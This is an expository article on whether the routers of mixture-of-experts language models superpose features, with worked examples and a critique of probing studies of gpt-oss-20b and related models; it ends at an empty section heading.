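# Superposition in the Router of Mixture-of-Experts Models

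## What does a router do, and what would superposition in it mean?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that runs only a small part of itself on each piece of input. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router (or gating network) picks a few of them for each piece. The other experts don't run, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one piece of input. The idea dates from 1991. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave it the sparse form that language models now use, with up to thousands of experts in a layer. This is now the normal way to build a large model. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis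 were all mixtures of experts.

Engineers adopted the mixture-of-experts design to save computation. It also appealed to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Most parts of an ordinary network respond to a mix of unrelated things, and there might be less of this mixing if each expert handled only its own sort of text. But the router has to sort the text, and it has far fewer numbers to work with than the layer it controls. The design may therefore reduce the mixing, or only move it from the experts to the router.

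### One layer, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. In a dense model (one without experts), a single feed-forward network in each layer processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with a set of experts.

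gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example because its weights are public and several studies of routing use it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 24 layers, a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, and 32 experts in each layer, from which the router selects 4 per token. Of its 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion are active for each token.

The layer first normalises the hidden state, which puts vectors of different lengths on a common scale. Call the result $x$. The router is a matrix $W_r$ with 32 rows, one per expert, and 2,880 columns. Multiplying it by $x$ gives 32 scores, the routing logits:

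$$s = W_r\,x$$

Each logit is the dot product of $x$ with one expert's row of the router matrix, so an expert scores highly when the hidden state points along its row. The router consists only of this matrix, which has 92,160 entries, while the experts in the same layer have nearly 800 million parameters.

Next comes top-k routing. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits, here 4, and ignores the other 28. Call the selected set $T$. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, gives each selected expert its share, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

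$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

If the four highest logits are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.55, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12, so the top expert supplies over half of the mixture.

Some models do these steps in a different order. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) takes the softmax over all the experts first and then selects. Softmax preserves order, so the same experts are selected either way, but their weights differ. If the other 28 logits in the example were all zero, the top expert would get a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.55, and the four weights would sum to about a third.

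The order of softmax and selection determines whether a router can learn when $k=1$. Training adjusts a network by following derivatives, and the choice of expert has no useful derivative, because a small change in the logits usually changes nothing until it abruptly swaps one expert for another. The router learns through the weights $g_i$ instead. If selection comes first and only one expert is selected, the softmax runs over a single number and always returns 1, so the router has nothing to learn from. Shazeer and colleagues selected first and conjectured that a router needs at least two active experts. Fedus and colleagues applied the softmax first and got good models with one.

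### Load balancing

Without intervention, routers tend to collapse. Shazeer and colleagues found that their gating network came to choose the same few experts every time. They explained that the chosen experts get more training and improve, so the router selects them even more often. Most of the layer then goes unused.

Sending too many tokens to one expert also causes a hardware problem. In the Switch design, each expert has room for a fixed number of tokens per batch (the set of tokens the model processes together), and any overflow skips the layer and passes on unchanged.

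The usual remedy is load balancing, an extra penalty during training that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. The version from Fedus and colleagues, for $N$ experts, is

$$\text{loss} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average softmax probability that the router gives to expert $i$ over the same batch. When tokens and probability are both spread evenly, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$ and the penalty comes to $\alpha$. When one expert takes everything, it comes to $\alpha N$, which for 32 experts is 32 times as much. The counts $f_i$ have no derivative, but the probabilities $P_i$ do, and the derivative of the penalty with respect to $P_i$ is proportional to $f_i$. So training pushes down hardest on the busiest expert. The authors tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled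 on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without getting in the way of the main task.

The penalty fixes how many tokens an expert gets, but not which ones. In gpt-oss-20b, the router selects 4 of 32 experts for each token, so an evenly loaded expert receives an eighth of all tokens. Almost no narrow concept makes up that much of ordinary text. An expert that ran only on organic chemistry, for example, would receive far fewer tokens. An evenly loaded expert must therefore either handle part of something very common or handle many narrow concepts.

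### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the token being a verb. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and that the state is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as we would expect if gender has its own direction.

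In a space of 2,880 dimensions, at most 2,880 directions can all be at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list, with a final step (a ReLU) that sets negative outputs to zero. In the simplest case, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was active only rarely, it began to store the others as well. A purely linear network, without the ReLU, never stored the extra features, however rarely they were active.

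In the five-feature case, the directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, taking dot products with the other directions gives 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the two far ones. These false readings, from features that are not present, are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant removes the 0.31s, so one active feature causes no trouble. But if two features whose directions are 144 degrees apart are active together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while each active one reads only 0.19, and the network gets that case badly wrong. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, any given pair coincides on only one token in ten thousand, so the network gains three extra features while making only occasional mistakes.

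Polysemanticity is different from superposition, though people often use the words interchangeably. A neuron (one coordinate of a layer's internal vector) is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) points out that features can be orthogonal and still not line up with the neurons. For example, suppose one feature raises two neurons equally, and another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The features are orthogonal, so they don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. The same can happen with experts.

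Finding the features of a real model is harder because they aren't known in advance. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to reconstruct each hidden state from a few active entries, called latents, in a large learned dictionary of directions. On the word "saffron" in a recipe, the active latents might include one for spices and one for lists of ingredients. Researchers label a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, but a latent may not match a feature of the model. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b with 131,072 latents, about 45 for every dimension of the hidden state, and with either 64 or 128 active at a time. At layer 16, these autoencoders failed to account for roughly a fifth of the variance in the hidden state, so any analysis built on them misses whatever is in that fifth.

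### Why sparse routing raised hopes

The expectation that experts would reduce superposition goes back to a few paragraphs in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition saves neurons by letting several rare features share one, but the paper argues that the real constraint is computation. A dense model runs every neuron on every token, even when the neuron contributes nothing, as with German-specific neurons on French text. A mixture of experts can leave those neurons off, so it can have $k$ times as many neurons for about the same computation, provided that only one in $k$ is needed at a time and that they switch on and off in blocks.

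Elhage and colleagues then imagine a model that computes only the neurons that fire. Say one neuron responds to feature A on 2% of tokens and to feature B on 3%, so it fires on about 5% of tokens. Two dedicated neurons would together fire about as often, so splitting the shared neuron adds computation only on tokens where A and B coincide, which are also the tokens where sharing does damage. Superposition therefore loses its advantage in such a model. Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition exploits a gap between how sparse neurons are and how sparse features are, and that "MoE eats that same gap", so mixtures of experts should have less superposition.

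They hedged this more than later citations suggest. They called the pay-per-firing limit "likely too optimistic" and said it was unclear how closely engineering constraints would let anyone approach it. They offered mixtures of experts as an example of why a competitive model without superposition remained plausible, without claiming that they were the right path. They also suggested that mixtures of experts might have disappointed on performance because dense models already got much of the same gain through superposition.

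A layer of gpt-oss-20b skips seven eighths of its experts on each token, but every neuron inside a selected expert still runs. The same paragraphs of the 2022 paper mention features for people so obscure that they turn up less than once in a million tokens. Skipping experts closes very little of the gap between how often neurons run and how often such features occur. By this argument, we should expect less superposition inside experts, but still plenty of it.

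Later work supports the claim of less superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues found this in toy models, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that neurons inside the experts of trained language models are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. But the argument concerns only the insides of experts, and assumes that German text reaches the German neurons. Lasy and colleagues point out that each expert could store its features cleanly while the decision to select that expert remained polysemantic.

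### Three claims about routing

"The router is in superposition" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Router superposition is a claim about the logits. A feature with direction $d$ in the normalised hidden state changes the 32 logits by $W_r d$. If the number of features that change the logits exceeds the number of independent dimensions the logits have, the features' effects must overlap, and we can't read all of the features from the logits without interference. The limit is 31 rather than 32 because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the selection nor the weights.

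Routing to an expert is polysemantic if the router selects that expert for several unrelated concepts. In a combination code, a set of experts selected together identifies a feature that no expert in the set identifies alone. A router that selects 4 of 32 experts has 35,960 possible sets, so such a code could distinguish many features, whether or not models use it.

A layer with four experts is enough to pull these apart. Let each feature add a fixed list of four numbers to the logits.

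A small example shows router superposition on its own. The layer selects one expert per token, every token belongs to one of four languages, and each language adds 3 to the logit of its own expert: French to expert 1, English to expert 2, German to expert 3, and Spanish to expert 4. A fifth feature, a capital first letter, adds 1 to the French expert's logit and subtracts 1 from the English expert's. It never changes which expert wins, since a capitalised English word still scores 2 for the English expert and 1 for the French. Each expert therefore runs for exactly one language, and with only one expert per token, combinations of experts can't encode anything. But five features act on only four logits, so their effects overlap: a capital letter changes the logits exactly as a little more French and a little less English would. If the layer takes the softmax before selecting, the capital letter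 also lowers the English expert's weight on an English word from 0.87 to 0.61.

Routing can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose again that one expert runs per token, but that only two features exist. One is for spices and adds (2, 1, 0, 0) to the logits. The other is for the preprocessor directives of the C programming language and adds (1, −2, 0, 0). Lasy and colleagues report a real expert that runs for both. Expert 1 wins in both cases, so it is polysemantic. But the two lists are orthogonal, so all four logits together distinguish spices from directives without error, and the difference is lost only when the router selects an expert.

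A layer that selects two of four experts per token can have a combination code without the other two. Suppose every token is a verb or a noun, in Spanish or French. Spanish adds (1, −1, 0, 0) to the router logits and French adds the reverse, while a verb adds (0, 0, 1, −1) and a noun adds the reverse. The top two are always one language expert and one part-of-speech expert. Each expert has a single meaning, and four logits have enough room for both contrasts. Only the pair of experts 1 and 3 identifies Spanish verbs. One could object that "Spanish verb" is two features occurring together, not a feature in its own right. This objection also applies to real models, where it is harder to settle because nobody knows in advance which conjunctions the model represents as single features.

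These cases are artificial. The spice example, for instance, leaves experts 2, 3 and 4 idle, which load balancing would penalize. If a layer uses one expert per token, every expert has at least one concept of its own, and some expert has two, then there are more concepts than experts, and router superposition follows if each concept has its own direction. One should therefore expect router superposition and polysemantic routing to occur together in a trained model, but they are different properties and need different measurements. Testing for router superposition requires passing feature directions through the router matrix and seeing how their effects overlap. A list of the unrelated topics that activate an expert is evidence of polysemantic routing, but it doesn't show what the logits contained before selection. Testing for a combination code requires checking whether the whole set of experts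 predicts the feature better than its best single member does.

Published papers use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" inconsistently. The "superposed specialisation" of Lasy and colleagues is polysemantic routing, a claim about which concepts share an expert. Chaudhari and colleagues write "more monosemantic" to mean less superposition inside an expert, whether or not its neurons line up with features. Ye and colleagues call experts polysemantic but paths monosemantic, meaning that a token's expert path, the sequence of experts that process it from layer to layer, picks out a concept that no single expert on the path does. This is also a combination code, but across layers rather than within one.

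## Must a router superpose concepts in order to route?

A router with 32 experts turns a hidden state of 2,880 numbers into 32 logits, so it can't pass on everything the hidden state contains. This loss of information doesn't by itself make the router superposed. Whether it must superpose concepts depends partly on the number of dimensions, and partly on how the hidden state already stores its features and which concepts share an expert.

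### Counting dimensions

The router matrix $R$ has one row for each of the $E$ experts. A feature with direction $d$ and strength $a$ adds $a\,Rd$ to the logits. We call $Rd$ the feature's image. Because each image is a list of $E$ numbers, at least one of any $E+1$ images is a weighted sum of the others. So if there are more than $E$ features, at least one changes the logits exactly as a weighted combination of the others would.

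The limit is really $E-1$, because a constant added to every logit has no effect on routing. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) reduces selection to pairwise comparisons. If $r_i$ is the row for expert $i$, then expert $i$ outranks expert $j$ when

$$(r_i - r_j)^\top x > 0$$

Only the differences between rows matter, and the differences among 32 rows span at most 31 dimensions. Some routers also add a fixed bias to each logit, which shifts the point at which one expert's logit exceeds another's but adds no dimensions.

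Ye and colleagues use the same linearity to split the hidden state into two parts. The router-visible part lies in the span of the router's rows. The router-blind part is orthogonal to every row, so it can't change any logit. In gpt-oss-20b, at least 2,848 of the 2,880 dimensions are blind. If the rows are linearly independent, the visible space also includes one direction that raises all 32 logits equally and so has no effect on routing.

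Other models have more experts, but the proportions are similar. These are four of the models for which Ye and colleagues list sizes:

| Model | Hidden state | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Dimensions that count for routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 127 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 8 | 127 |

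Nobody knows how many features share these dimensions, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder can stand in for them. For gpt-oss-20b, there are 131,072 latents, up to 128 of them active per token, compared with 31 routing dimensions. For OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Lasy and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active, compared with 63 routing dimensions.

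The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents before training, so these figures don't measure how many features the models have. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several latents. They also cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The autoencoders in the routing study also work on the hidden state before the layer's attention step, while the router reads it afterwards. Still, the counting argument needs only 32 features that affect the logits in gpt-oss-20b, or 64 in OLMoE, and it would be very surprising if a language model had fewer.

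### What the logits lose

The number of features active at once also matters. Suppose 128 features are active on a token of gpt-oss-20b, and we know which ones but not their strengths. Finding the strengths means solving 31 equations for 128 unknowns, so there are at least 97 independent ways to change the strengths without changing the routing. No decoder can recover the strengths from the logits alone, because different strengths produce the same logits.

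OLMoE is less clear-cut, with 32 active features and 63 dimensions. If we knew which 32 features were active, we could normally solve for their strengths, but we would also have to work out which ones they are. Two different sets of 32 can include 64 features between them, so ruling out every possible confusion would require any 64 images to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 63 dimensions.

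Missing by one is a coincidence of the autoencoder's settings, and practical recovery needs far more room anyway. Elhage and colleagues quote the standard result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements. Recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ takes a number of dimensions on the order of

$$k \log(n/k)$$

By coincidence, $n/k$ is 1,024 for both models. Without the constant factor, the formula gives about 887 dimensions for gpt-oss-20b and 222 for OLMoE. Solved for the number of active features, the formula suggests that 31 dimensions could carry about three active features out of 131,072, and 63 dimensions about seven out of 32,768. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

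How much can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two rarely active features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance of both, while any linear decoder misses at least half. They therefore define superposition more strictly than most authors, requiring that the directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated error.

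By that definition, the logits of gpt-oss-20b don't hold 128 active features in superposition, because most of the information about those features is lost. Router superposition is a weaker property, since it doesn't require the features to be recoverable from the logits. The stricter property might still hold for the smaller group of features that strongly affect the logits, if only a few of them are active at a time.

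### Sorting is easier than reading back

A router only has to sort hidden states into groups. It doesn't have to reconstruct any feature, and the selected experts receive the whole hidden state $x$, including any information missing from the logits.

In a layer with two experts, one of which runs per token, routing depends only on the difference between the two logits, so it has a single dimension. Suppose the hidden state $x$ represents 1,000 concepts in orthogonal directions, one present at a time. Half of them raise the difference by 1 and the other half lower it by 1. The router then sends every concept to its intended expert. The difference doesn't identify which of the 500 concepts on one side is present, but the selected expert also receives $x$, which does.

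This is a many-to-one partition, in which many inputs get the same label and the label isn't meant to distinguish them. Superposition in the strict sense is an attempt to keep features distinguishable in too few dimensions. The two-expert router has 1,000 features acting on one dimension, so it does count as router superposition, but the overlap is harmless as long as concepts on the same side should go to the same expert. It causes a problem only when concepts from opposite sides occur together. If they are equally strong, they cancel and the router has no basis for choosing.

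The shape of the groups depends on how many experts run. Chaudhari and colleagues show that when the router selects one expert, each expert's region is a convex cone. If two hidden states go to an expert, so does any weighted average of them, and so does either one multiplied by a positive number. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to routers that select $k > 1$ experts. Each set of $k$ experts has a convex region, but a single expert's region is the union of the regions of all the sets that include it, which is generally not convex.

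Suppose a router selects two of three experts, and two hidden states give the logits (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Expert 1 ranks second in both cases, so it runs in both. The average of the two hidden states has logits (1, 1.5, 1.5), so expert 1 does not run there. With $k$ above one, an expert can therefore run in separate areas of the hidden space without running in between.

A router needs few dimensions to be able to select any set of experts. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, studied routers that compress the hidden state to $r$ numbers and then score the experts from those. They proved that, for a fixed number of selected experts, every possible set can be selectable even if $r$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. The construction starts with one dimension per expert, where any set is easy to select, and applies a random projection to fewer dimensions. Such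 projections roughly preserve dot products, so the selected experts still score higher than the others.

Wong and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the lead of the selected experts over the rest must be at least $\eta$, with router rows and compressed states no longer than 1, then selecting $F$ different sets requires

$$r \ge \frac{\log F}{\log(1 + 2/\eta)}$$

For the 35,960 possible sets in gpt-oss-20b and a lead of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of just 4 dimensions. The router may need more than that, but 31 are certainly enough. If the router's rows are linearly independent, then for any choice of logits there is a hidden state that produces them, so the router can select any set. Balanced use of the experts needn't take many dimensions either. For normally distributed inputs, one constructed router uses 32 experts equally often with only 5 dimensions.

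They also trained small models to memorise a made-up phone book, with 192 experts per layer and 4 selected per token. A model with a 16-dimensional router memorised as many entries as one with the standard router. The proofs are about which sets of experts a router can select for some input, not whether it selects the right set for the inputs it gets. The phone book experiment gives some evidence on whether it does, but only for one simple task.

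A router may even ignore the features that its experts use. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, analysed a mathematical model in which data come from several clusters. Each cluster has its own average position and its own feature that determines the correct output. They proved that during training the router's rows line up with the average positions, while the experts learn the features. They assumed that the two kinds of direction are orthogonal to make the analysis tractable, but they believe this assumption is not essential. This router therefore sorts inputs correctly without recovering any of the features that determine the outputs. It still detects which cluster an input belongs to, which one could reasonably call a feature too.

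### A worked example of interference

So far the features have mostly been orthogonal in the hidden state. When features aren't orthogonal, a concept unrelated to either of two experts can change which of them runs.

Take a layer with three experts, A, B and C, that selects one per token. Six features matter, all with directions of length 1. To have names for them, let $d_1$ be medicine, $d_2$ sports scores, $d_3$ chemistry, $d_4$ dates, $d_5$ cooking and $d_6$ place names. Each row of the router is the sum of two of them:

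$$A = d_1 + d_2, \qquad B = d_3 + d_4, \qquad C = d_5 + d_6$$

Sports scores, dates and place names are orthogonal to everything else. The other three overlap:

$$d_1 \cdot d_3 = 0.3, \qquad d_1 \cdot d_5 = -0.2, \qquad d_3 \cdot d_5 = 0.4$$

Now take a token about medicine and chemistry, with hidden state $0.6\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_3$. Its logits for A and B are

$$A: \; 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.75, \qquad B: \; 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.68$$

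The logit for C is only 0.08, so A runs. Adding some cooking, $0.4\,d_5$, changes A's logit by $0.4 \times (-0.2) = -0.08$ and B's by $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The logits are now 0.67 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.48 for C. B runs instead, although the token contains as much medicine and chemistry as before and neither A's row nor B's has a term for cooking.

Whether the choice flips depends on what Lasy and colleagues call the routing margin, the gap between an expert's logit and the score it has to beat. A's margin over B was 0.07, and each unit of cooking reduces it by 0.6, so any strength above about 0.12 flips the choice. If the layer selected two experts per token, the same interference would change less, because A and B would run in both cases and only their weights would move, from 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B to 0.46 and 0.54.

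Suppose instead that all six directions are orthogonal. The first token now has logits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and adding cooking makes them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so A runs both times. Each row still responds to two concepts, and a token containing only sports scores would also go to A. Medicine and sports scores have the same image, (1, 0, 0), so the logits don't distinguish them. Their contributions also add up, so a token with 0.35 of each gives A a logit of 0.7, enough to outweigh 0.6 of chemistry. The router therefore still has six features acting on two dimensions, and the selection of each expert is still polysemantic, but cooking no longer affects the choice between A and B.

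Overlap in the hidden state doesn't always have to reach the logits. In the first version of the example, we could replace A's row with

$$A' = 1.27\,d_1 - 0.57\,d_3 + 0.48\,d_5 + d_2$$

This row has a dot product of 1 with medicine and, apart from rounding, 0 with chemistry and cooking. Correcting B and C in the same way restores the logits 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. But a row can cancel other features only if its own feature isn't a linear combination of them. In 2,880 dimensions, it can't cancel 131,071 others that together span the space. Interference in the hidden state then carries over to the router, whose rows can only determine where it does the least damage.

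Suppose a router row of length 1 points along one feature, and 127 other features are active at the same strength in random directions in 2,880 dimensions. The row's own feature contributes 1 to its score, and the others together add random interference of about $\sqrt{127/2880} \approx 0.21$. For OLMoE, with 31 other features in 2,048 dimensions, the interference is about 0.12. Real features have neither random directions nor equal strengths, so these figures are only a rough guide, but interference of 0.21 could easily decide a close contest between experts.

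*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives how many dimensions a linear reader needs. For features in random directions, reading $k$ active ones out of $m$ with high probability takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log m$. Keeping the error small for every possible combination takes roughly $k^2$. For 128 active features, that is over 16,000 dimensions even before constants and logarithms, far more than a hidden state of 2,880 dimensions provides. So we should expect some combinations of features to cause errors in any linear router, even if most don't. Normalising the hidden state first doesn't help, because it scales the signal and the interference by the same factor.

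The overlap I have been treating as damage may be useful. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that similar directions help a model to read both, though they hurt on unusual combinations such as Christmas in July. Similarly, if expert B is the best one for tokens that mix medicine, chemistry and cooking, the flip in the example is correct. We can't tell from the dot products alone whether it is.

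### What the geometry leaves open

Having few experts doesn't by itself force the router to superpose features. If the hidden state stored its features at right angles to one another, the router could build its rows from 31 of them, and the rest would not affect the logits. Such a router would be odd because it would ignore almost every feature, but the geometry allows it.

A router cannot avoid superposing concepts if the hidden state is itself superposed. In gpt-oss-20b, the directions that have no effect on routing span a space with at least 2,849 dimensions, and exactly 2,849 if the rows of the router's weight matrix are linearly independent. In that case, barring special alignments among the features, at most 2,849 features can lie inside that space. If the model had as many features as the autoencoder has latents, at least 128,223 of them would affect routing.

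Many of these effects would be small, but the router can't make them all negligible. If the features' directions are spread evenly over the hidden state, then whatever rows the router has, an average of 31/2,880 of a feature's squared length, or about 1%, falls in the dimensions that count for routing. A typical feature would then have about a tenth of its length there, and in OLMoE about a sixth. A router can be much more sensitive to a few chosen features than to the rest, but it can't be sensitive to those alone. How strongly trained routers favor a few features has to be measured.

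The router may also influence the hidden state. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022) showed that one term of the training gradient pulls hidden states toward combinations of the router's rows. At the extreme, this would confine the hidden state to as many dimensions as there are experts, and all the features would have to share them. But the gradient has a second term, and trained models haven't collapsed that far. Ye and colleagues found plenty of information about language and token identity in the router-blind part.

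Lasy and colleagues argue from the pigeonhole principle that if there are more narrow categories than experts, some expert must take several. This is sound as long as each category goes mainly to one expert, but it doesn't determine which categories share an expert. One expert could take related categories, such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures, or unrelated ones, such as anatomy, sports scores and punctuation. The router's linear form doesn't favour either arrangement, since a row can be the sum of two related directions as easily as of two unrelated ones. If experts in trained models turn out to run for unrelated concepts, the explanation must lie in the data and the training, because a router with this few dimensions could also have grouped related concepts together.

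## What do trained routers read from the hidden state?

The geometry allows a router to ignore almost every feature or to respond a little to all of them. Researchers can examine trained routers directly because a router is a single matrix and many models are public. Ye and colleagues did this for six models: gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.5-Air, Granite-4-Tiny and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ran about two million tokens of web text through each model and recorded the hidden states and selected experts at every layer.

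### Computing the visible part

Their tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes the router matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$R = U\,\Sigma\,V^\top$$

For a router with 32 experts, $V$ holds at most 32 directions in the hidden state, each of length 1 and orthogonal to the others. $\Sigma$ holds a positive gain for each direction, and $U$ holds a pattern of effects over the experts. Multiplying a hidden state by $R$ amounts to measuring it along each direction in $V$, multiplying each measurement by its gain, and adding up the corresponding patterns. Nothing else about the hidden state enters the logits. The router-visible and router-blind parts are therefore

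$$x_{\text{vis}} = VV^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{blind}} = x - x_{\text{vis}}, \qquad R\,x_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

This holds exactly, provided that $x$ is the normalised state that the router multiplies.

*RARE* (2026) uses this split to steer a model without disturbing its routing. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour, but this can also change which experts the router selects. *RARE* removes the visible part of the vector, so the routing logits at that layer stay the same. The logits at later layers can still change, because each layer's router has its own blind directions, so *RARE* repeats the correction at each later layer it protects.

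The split also discards the gains in $\Sigma$, so a direction with a tiny gain counts as visible, just like one that dominates the logits. A visible direction can change the logits but may have little influence on routing.

### The largest coordinates

To see where the influence lies, Ye and colleagues computed the average absolute value of each coordinate of the hidden state over about 500,000 tokens, and the average absolute weight that the router gives it. The two correlate at about 0.6 on average, so routers tend to put their largest weights on coordinates that are already large. The correlation varies a lot among the layers they list, from 0.11 in an early layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

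They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the top-ranked expert from only the largest 2% of coordinates (about 58 in gpt-oss-20b and 40 in OLMoE). The paper's summary reports 38–78% accuracy, though the detailed results for GLM-4.5-Air go down to 31%. Probes on a random 2% of coordinates scored between 1% and 6%, which is close to chance. Accuracy rose quickly as the probes used more of the largest coordinates, and levelled off at around 5% of all coordinates.

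This experiment is correlational, although the paper calls it a causal validation and concludes that the largest coordinates are "causally sufficient" to drive routing. The probe learns its own weights and doesn't use or change the router's. If the large coordinates are correlated with smaller ones that the router also uses, the probe can predict the expert from the large ones alone, even if the router's choice depends on the small ones. Large coordinates also aren't necessarily visible, since a single coordinate usually lies partly in the visible space and partly in the blind space.

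A causal test would change what goes into the router and count how many selections change. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports such a test on routers that take a separate state vector as well as the hidden state. Removing the state vector's contribution to the logits, with everything else fixed, changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of routing decisions in one model and 69.9% in another. One could similarly replace the smaller 98% of coordinates with their averages, run the original router, and see how often it still selects the same experts.

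### Why the blind part predicts the expert

The most instructive results in the paper come from probes on the two parts of the hidden state. Each probe had to name the top-ranked expert, either at the current layer or at the next one. These are the approximate accuracies over the six models:

| Probe sees | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 99% | 35% |
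| Router-blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% score is more a check on the calculation than a new finding. The router's logits are a linear function of the visible part, so a linear probe could score 100% by learning the router's weights.

The 67% is more surprising, because the blind part has no effect on the choice it predicts. It can still predict the choice because most features lie partly in both spaces. Suppose that French text adds a vector of length 10 to the hidden state, with a component of length 1 that is visible to the router and a blind component of length about 9.95, and that the visible component is enough to get expert 7 selected. A probe on the blind part easily detects the blind component and correctly predicts expert 7. But erasing that component would leave every logit unchanged, while erasing the visible one could stop expert 7 from being selected, even though 99% of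 the squared length of the French signal would still be in the hidden state.

Being able to predict a token's expert from a property is therefore weak evidence that the router uses that property. If a probe finds that a token's language predicts its expert, the router may be responding to language or to something correlated with it, such as alphabet or subject. In their appendix, Ye and colleagues likewise describe any link between the blind part and routing as correlative.

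Their interpretation of the next-layer results needs similar care. They found that the visible part changes a lot from one layer to the next, while the blind part changes little, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. They concluded that the features used for routing are short-lived, and that experts turn blind content into the signal for the next routing decision.

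But suppose that the hidden state didn't change between two layers of gpt-oss-20b, and that the two routers had unrelated rows. The visible parts would then have a cosine similarity of about 32/2,880, or 0.01, and the blind parts about 0.99. Much of the contrast could therefore arise because successive routers read different directions. The probe results fit this too, since nearly all of the hidden state is blind at any one layer, and most of what the next router reads is therefore likely to be in the blind part already. The experts may well prepare the next routing decision, but the probes can't distinguish this from information that stays unchanged until a later router reads it.

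### Language, token identity and position

Ye and colleagues also probed both parts for three surface features: the language of the text, the identity of the token (among the 100 most common) and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the blind part contained more information about each feature. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last. They conclude that routing makes little use of these features.

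However, the two parts differ greatly in size. In gpt-oss-20b, the part visible to the router has at most 32 dimensions and the other part has at least 2,848, so almost any feature would be easier to find in the larger part, whatever the router did. The paper doesn't compare the visible part with random subspaces of the same size, which would be a fairer test. The change with depth is better evidence, because the sizes stay the same from layer to layer.

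Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found a similar change with depth in which experts were selected. They put the word "apple" into everyday text and into computer code and compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The selections overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. Early routing seems to depend largely on the token itself and later routing more on its context, although this is only an illustration using one word.

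### Similar hidden states get similar logits

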